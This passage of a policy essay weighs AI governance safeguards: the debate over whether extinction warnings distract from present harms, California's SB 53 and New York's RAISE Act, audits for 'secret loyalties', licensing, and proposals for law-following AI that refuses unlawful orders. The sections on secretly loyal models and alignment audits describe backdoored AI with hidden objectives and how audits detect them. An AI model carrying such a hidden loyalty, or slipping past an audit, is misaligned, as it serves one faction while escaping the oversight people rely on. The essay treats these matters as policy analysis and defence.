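Before the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, Damini Satija, who led Amnesty's work on algorithms, said it should not "be led by speculative discourses on 'existential threats'" at the expense of people already suffering from AI (Amnesty International, 2023). She noted that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had just praised AI as a way to catch benefit cheats, and she contrasted this with the case of the Dutch parents whom a discriminatory algorithm had helped to target. According to the British union federation TUC, Amnesty, Liberty and Privacy International also signed an open letter criticising the exclusion of civil society from the summit. Some groups did attend, and they asked for regulation of well-established harms in CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023).

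Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best test of whether warnings about extinction distract the public from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

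The experiments showed participants a few headlines, which cannot reproduce years of news coverage, and the participants were not ministers or donors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

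Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, tested messages about AI and concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public engagement. Concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument step by step and finds little support for it. For example, critics say that talk of extinction creates hype and draws in investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success increased both investment and fear. It also observes that companies worry a good deal about immediate harms because these can damage their brands.

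Money and political access are harder to assess. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. One of its fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. These are signs of influence, but they don't show that anyone harmed by AI lost help because of it. If the foundation had not funded safety research, it might have spent the money on malaria or farm animals rather than on lawyers for welfare claimants.

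The EU AI Act's timetable looks partly like what Amnesty feared. Developers of the most capable models already have duties, while people affected by AI in hiring, welfare and policing must wait until the end of 2027 for protection. But the Act's first bans dealt with present harms, and the later delay has other explanations, including unfinished technical standards and pressure from industry.

The public does not seem to have stopped caring about present harms, but nobody has studied governments and funders well enough to rule out that they have been distracted. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice call the conflict a "false choice", and some measures do serve both redress and prevention. For instance, courts that can obtain a government's records would help both a welfare claimant and someone investigating a secret loyalty. Other measures compete for the same officials, money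 and parliamentary time, so Amnesty's concern is legitimate whenever a government has to choose.

### Safeguards that could cause lock-in

Howard also fears that the effects of safety regulation could be impossible to undo. He writes that a licensing board that decided who could build the world's most powerful technology would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". People who wanted power would try to join the board or the few companies it had approved. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that the greatest risks from technology have historically generally come from the people who control it.

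Bostrom recognises the same danger in his own proposals. If an extreme ideology or a special interest captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow an experiment that revealed a better way to live. He also notes that one dominant superpower could, in theory, provide all the control his hypothesis requires, whether or not anyone considered it legitimate.

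An agency able to stop anyone on Earth from building a dangerous AI would need most of the powers of the near-permanent institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe in *AGI and Lock-in*. The agency's founders might have good intentions, but their successors would inherit those powers. Even a small chance of abuse matters. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to delay military AI, a 7% chance was enough to cancel the whole benefit of waiting.

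This objection applies mainly to safeguards that concentrate power, and much less to a ban on police face recognition or a rule that armies must buy AI from several suppliers. But someone still has to enforce these rules, which is difficult when they apply to a head of government. An inspector without power could not stop a president from buying robot soldiers that obey only him, but one with enough force to stop him might become the next danger. One option is to divide veto power among several bodies, none of which could use it to rule.

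A lack of strong safeguards can also lead to lock-in. One company might pull far ahead without oversight, or, as Howard's critics fear, open models might make a terrible attack possible. Bostrom expects that the public would demand universal surveillance after such a disaster, and a government that built it in a panic would probably take less care over who could switch it off.

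## Safeguards that keep courts able to act

Some safeguards against entrenchment divide power while others concentrate it in one office, so a decisive objection to one safeguard may not apply to another. In rights law, courts use a principle called *proportionality* to judge measures that restrict people's freedom. With two additions, the same principle can help judge these safeguards.

### Six questions

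Prussian judges used an early form of proportionality in the nineteenth century to restrain the police. The European Court of Human Rights, Germany's Constitutional Court and Canada's Supreme Court now use versions of it. They ask whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something milder would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the burden. The European court also requires the measure to have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it.

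*S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008) concerned English police who had kept the DNA of a boy acquitted of attempted robbery and a man whose harassment case prosecutors had dropped. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that DNA records help to catch criminals. But it held unanimously that letting police keep the records of unconvicted suspects indefinitely, however minor the alleged offence or young the suspect, was disproportionate.

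Proportionality was designed for rules that restrict ordinary people, and it takes for granted that a court will be there to correct mistakes. A test for safeguards against entrenchment has to ask about both:

- Is there a clear legal basis, which a legislature adopted in public?
- Does the safeguard bind those who hold great power rather than the public?
- Is it the least intrusive means that works?
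- Can a court review it, in a case that somebody has standing to bring?
- Does it expire unless lawmakers renew it?
- What is left if its holder abuses it?

Expiry dates should apply to powers, not to limits on power. An agency's authority to inspect data centres should lapse unless lawmakers still think it necessary. But if a rule against one person commanding a robot army lapsed after five years, an ambitious president could escape it just by blocking its renewal.

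### Disclosure and whistleblower laws

California's SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

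Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's main duties for developers. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

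The law also protects whistleblowers who warn regulators or their employer about catastrophic dangers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who came across a secret loyalty would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

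Outsiders will see only part of what companies report under California's *SB 53*, because it exempts incident reports, risk assessments and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. It leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company in the top group. Its definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow for this purpose, since it requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A company could build secretly loyal models for years without causing either.

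New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed a version that would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the agreed changes removed that ban. California's law also followed a tougher bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to that bill (Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*).

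Congress could override both state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

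The White House has also pressured individual states. In Utah, a frontier AI bill sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator.

Disclosure laws do well on the six questions because they take nothing from the public and give officials little they could abuse. Their weakness is effectiveness, because a report about a dangerous model protects people only if someone has the power and will to act on it.

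### Checks for hidden loyalties

A company's published framework could be fully accurate and still omit a loyalty that its chief executive had secretly built into a model. Forethought therefore recommends *alignment audits*, which look for hidden objectives. Auditors may need access to training data. In an experiment Forethought cites, by Marks and colleagues, teams that could see a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not. Forethought also wants auditors to see the training code and its full change history, because a sophisticated loyalty may need unusual code.

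Companies can make such a loyalty harder to insert by splitting development between teams so that nobody controls every stage, and by having several people review all the code. They can also store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that anyone can later check whether the model has changed. These precautions have to work against the company's most senior executives, who are best placed to demand an exception.

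If one project got far ahead, auditors would probably need that project's AI to examine its models, and the AI might share any secret loyalty in them. Forethought therefore recommends against merging AI development into a single project unless other dangers require it.

Most audits today depend on the company's consent, as METR's reviews of Anthropic did. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the June draft would instead require two audits a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Auditors intrude mainly on trade secrets, but they could also read customers' conversations with a model. A good law would therefore let them see how the company built the model but not what people privately asked it. A corrupt auditor could approve a dangerous model, but a second auditor could recheck the model.

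### Access for other branches and outside bodies

A legislature or court may be unable to check a government that uses much better AI than it has. Rulemaking already involves a lot of material. Caputo gives the example of US regulators who took three years to change one number in an air quality standard and had to process 700,000 public comments. If AI let an agency write such a rule in a week, a congressional committee without similar tools could hardly tell whether the agency's reasons were sound.

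Forethought would give different groups access to different AI capabilities. AI that is good at strategy should usually be public, or at least available to every political party, auditors and foreign governments. AI that can break into computers should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Military AI should not spread widely, but several government bodies should oversee it. SB 53 made a modest start on wider access by setting up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

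In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) support a similar division of power by treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. They argue that laws built on individual rights to transparency and redress offer few ways to challenge how AI concentrates power. Robert Williams's case partly supports this, since his settlement changed how Detroit police use face recognition but did not stop them from using it. However, calling AI an actor can draw attention away from the companies and officials who control it.

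Of these designs, shared AI leaves people best able to resist if someone abuses it, because others have access too. But each new user might misuse the AI or let it leak. Courts would also struggle to review the arrangement, because there is no legal standard for how capable a parliament's AI must be.

### Bans and warrant rules for surveillance

A ban stops the state from using a surveillance tool, while a warrant rule lets officials use it if a judge agrees. Both restrict officials and leave the public freer, and neither gives anyone a new power to abuse. But they are hard to pass and to keep in place. New Orleans, for example, banned police use of face recognition in 2020 and relaxed the ban two years later.

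The ACLU and EFF have campaigned for stronger warrant rules in Congress. In April 2024 the House voted on a proposal to require intelligence agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages among those collected under the 2008 law at issue in *Clapper*. The proposal failed on a 212–212 tie. A week later the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never passed it.

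AI could weaken existing warrant rules. Judges can consider each application carefully because police have the staff to prepare only a limited number. If software produced ten thousand well-written applications overnight, a judge would have to rush them, delay them or use AI to read them. Automated policing would therefore require a limit on the number of warrant applications, or more judges.

### Licences for large training runs

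Under a licensing scheme, developers would report how much computing power they planned to use, and above some threshold they would need permission to train or release a model. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that chips are convenient to regulate because officials can detect and count them and only a few companies make them. A 2023 order by President Biden required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

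In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The six questions have very different answers for reporting and blocking. Under a reporting duty, officials learn who is building the largest models but gain no power to stop them. A power to block could prevent a disaster, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss the head of almost any agency that held it. A president could then order the agency to refuse a licence to a company that had criticised him. The government's treatment of Anthropic makes this danger plausible. Critics also fear that licences would favour large companies and require ever more surveillance.

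A narrower power would be safer. The agency could delay a model for, say, thirty days, after which the model could go ahead unless a court extended the delay. The government would have to bring evidence to get an extension, as it does for a warrant, and the agency could not keep a rival out of the market by doing nothing.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI in the most dangerous government roles to refuse illegal orders, and to refuse illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Otherwise it would do as its superiors asked. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study, notes that the proposal rests on the old legal principle that an agent owes obedience only within the law. Engineers would not have to turn statutes into code, because language models can already read them. OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in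 2025, while GPT-3.5 earned no grade above a B in 2022.

One of their examples involves a prisoner rather than a coup. He needs medicine every day for a month or his eyesight will suffer permanent damage. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the doses. The prisoner cannot reach his lawyer until the next day, which is too late. He can still sue the warden under Section 1983, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under that law. The medical staff would not be liable either, since the system had deceived them, and in some states he could not sue the state itself, which would leave him with no remedy.

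The proposed solution is to test each system before the government may use it, and to allow only those that reliably follow the law. Courts could set aside orders from unapproved systems, and Congress could let people sue the federal government for the harm those systems caused. A test might miss a secret loyalty, so this design depends on the audits described above.

If the system relied on its own interpretation of what is unlawful, it might reach a conclusion that hardly any lawyer shared and apply it everywhere at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would rule. It would have to ignore some facts, because a system that expected to hide the evidence, bribe a juror or obtain a pardon might correctly predict that a plain crime would go unpunished.

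Many rules that bind a president never come before a court, so the system would have few rulings to rely on. The president can normally decide what these rules mean for the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could make a system refuse an interpretation the president had adopted. This is the most serious gap in the proposal, because a president who wanted to misuse the army would probably begin by getting his own lawyers to approve it.

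Courts are also slower than machines. Anthropic waited 17 days for its injunction, but an automated police force could arrest thousands of people in an hour. The system would therefore have to refuse first and let a judge decide afterwards. This would help people who might never have brought a claim, because after a refusal the officials would have to go to court instead.

Refusing a lawful order does harm too. Suppose that obeying an unlawful order would cause a loss of *O* and refusing a lawful one a loss of *R*. If the system thinks there is a probability *p* that the order is unlawful, it does less harm on average by refusing when

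p > R / (R + O)

If wrongly arresting an opposition leader would do 95 units of harm and delaying a lawful arrest by a day would do 5, the system should refuse whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance that the order is unlawful. The threshold is the harm of a wrong refusal divided by the sum of the two harms. For a system that controls air defences, failing to shoot down a missile might be as bad as shooting down an airliner, so the threshold would be 50%. These figures are invented, but the formula holds for any others. Having judges on call would help, because a quick ruling reduces the harm of a wrong refusal and so lets the system refuse at a lower probability that the order is unlawful.

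Scholars at a 2025 workshop on the proposal warned that a weapon that wrongly refused to fire at a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it, according to the proceedings that O'Keefe and colleagues published. They also had concerns about civilian uses. People resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support, and a system might learn that men commit more violent crimes than women and then refuse a man's request that it would have granted to a woman.

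Judges will sometimes disagree, as the two courts did over Anthropic, and a government purchasing system would have had to obey both rulings. Another danger is that a single judge could change how every such system in the country behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending these disputes to three district judges picked at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for some election cases.

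Such panels help as long as most judges are independent. If a government had captured 10% of the judges, a random panel would have a captured majority about 3% of the time. At 60%, that chance would rise to about 65%, and random selection would work in the government's favour. A system that predicted court rulings would follow captured courts too, so in March 2017 it would have accepted the Venezuelan tribunal's takeover of the National Assembly's powers.

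One precaution is to forbid some actions whatever a court says, such as arresting legislators to prevent a vote. Forethought points out that separate bans are needed anyway, because some steps towards a coup, such as inserting a secret loyalty, may not be illegal. But a fixed list can obstruct legitimate change. Péter Magyar's party ended the Hungarian president's term by constitutional amendment in 2026, and a cautious system might have wrongly classified this as a coup. It would be safer for the system to stop and require approval from several institutions, including some that the government does not control.

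A government could also replace a system that refused its orders. Caputo proposes that a significant change to an agency's AI should count as a change to the rule it applies, and so require a new legal procedure. If this covered the police and army, a president could not quickly and quietly replace a law-following system with an obedient one. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might still remove many safeguards. It argues that this would be harder if other powerful people stood to lose by it, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity.

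Even a system that worked perfectly would only enforce existing law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action may be harmless when one person does it and damaging when AI does it on a vast scale. The system would not refuse the visa order in Rozenshtein's example, because the order would be lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a government could instead keep AI out of some roles. They are sceptical of broad bans, partly because the state may need AI to supervise other AI and partly because rival countries may not limit their own use of it. For prisons and riot police, where acting a few seconds faster seldom matters, keeping people in charge seems the simpler protection.

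### How the designs compare

| Design | Clear legal basis in the US | Binds the powerful | Least intrusive means | Court review | Expiry | If its holder abuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and whistleblower laws | Yes, in two states | Yes | Yes, but may be too weak | Yes | Not needed | Little harm |
| Checks for hidden loyalties | Mostly voluntary | Yes | Yes, if auditors avoid users' data | Only with a new law | Useful for inspection powers | Other auditors can check again |
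| Shared access to strong models | Hardly any | Yes | Depends on the ability shared | Difficult | Not needed | Others can resist, but misuse can spread |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | No | Yes | Yes, where AI is needed at all | Yes, with fast panels | For each system's approval, not the duty | Depends on who can replace the system |
| Surveillance bans and warrant rules | Yes, in some places | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Little harm |
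| Licences with a power to block | Only in draft | Partly | Disputed | Yes, but judges may defer | Essential | One office could shut out rivals |

Disclosure has the widest support. Two groups concerned with advanced AI, Encode and the Secure AI Project, were among the sponsors of SB 53, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Forethought wants secure channels for whistleblowers. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt most forecasts of catastrophe, support similar measures. By contrast, unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to the June draft, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

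Each of the other designs draws support mainly from one side. Rights groups have led the campaigns for surveillance bans and warrants. Forethought also fears government surveillance, but its main recommendations are about who controls AI, not when police need a warrant. The proposals for loyalty checks, shared access and law-following AI come mostly from researchers. Rights groups came closest to endorsing these proposals when they supported Anthropic in court, but they were supporting a company's right to refuse, which is different from supporting machines that decide what is lawful.

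People disagree most about licensing. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice have backed it, while Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose it. O'Keefe and colleagues want strict tests for government AI but are unsure about private developers. They warn that badly designed approval rules could seriously restrict personal liberty.

Some disagreements would remain under any redesign. The ACLU wants police to stop using face recognition, so it would object even to a system that ran only lawful searches. The conflict is sharpest over a weapon that anyone could make with cheap AI. Limits on presidents and companies would not stop a lone attacker, and sharing strong models would give that attacker better tools. The universal surveillance that Bostrom describes might stop the attack, but it would not bind the powerful, however many judges supervised it. A rights group that accepted it would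 give up much of what the group exists to defend.
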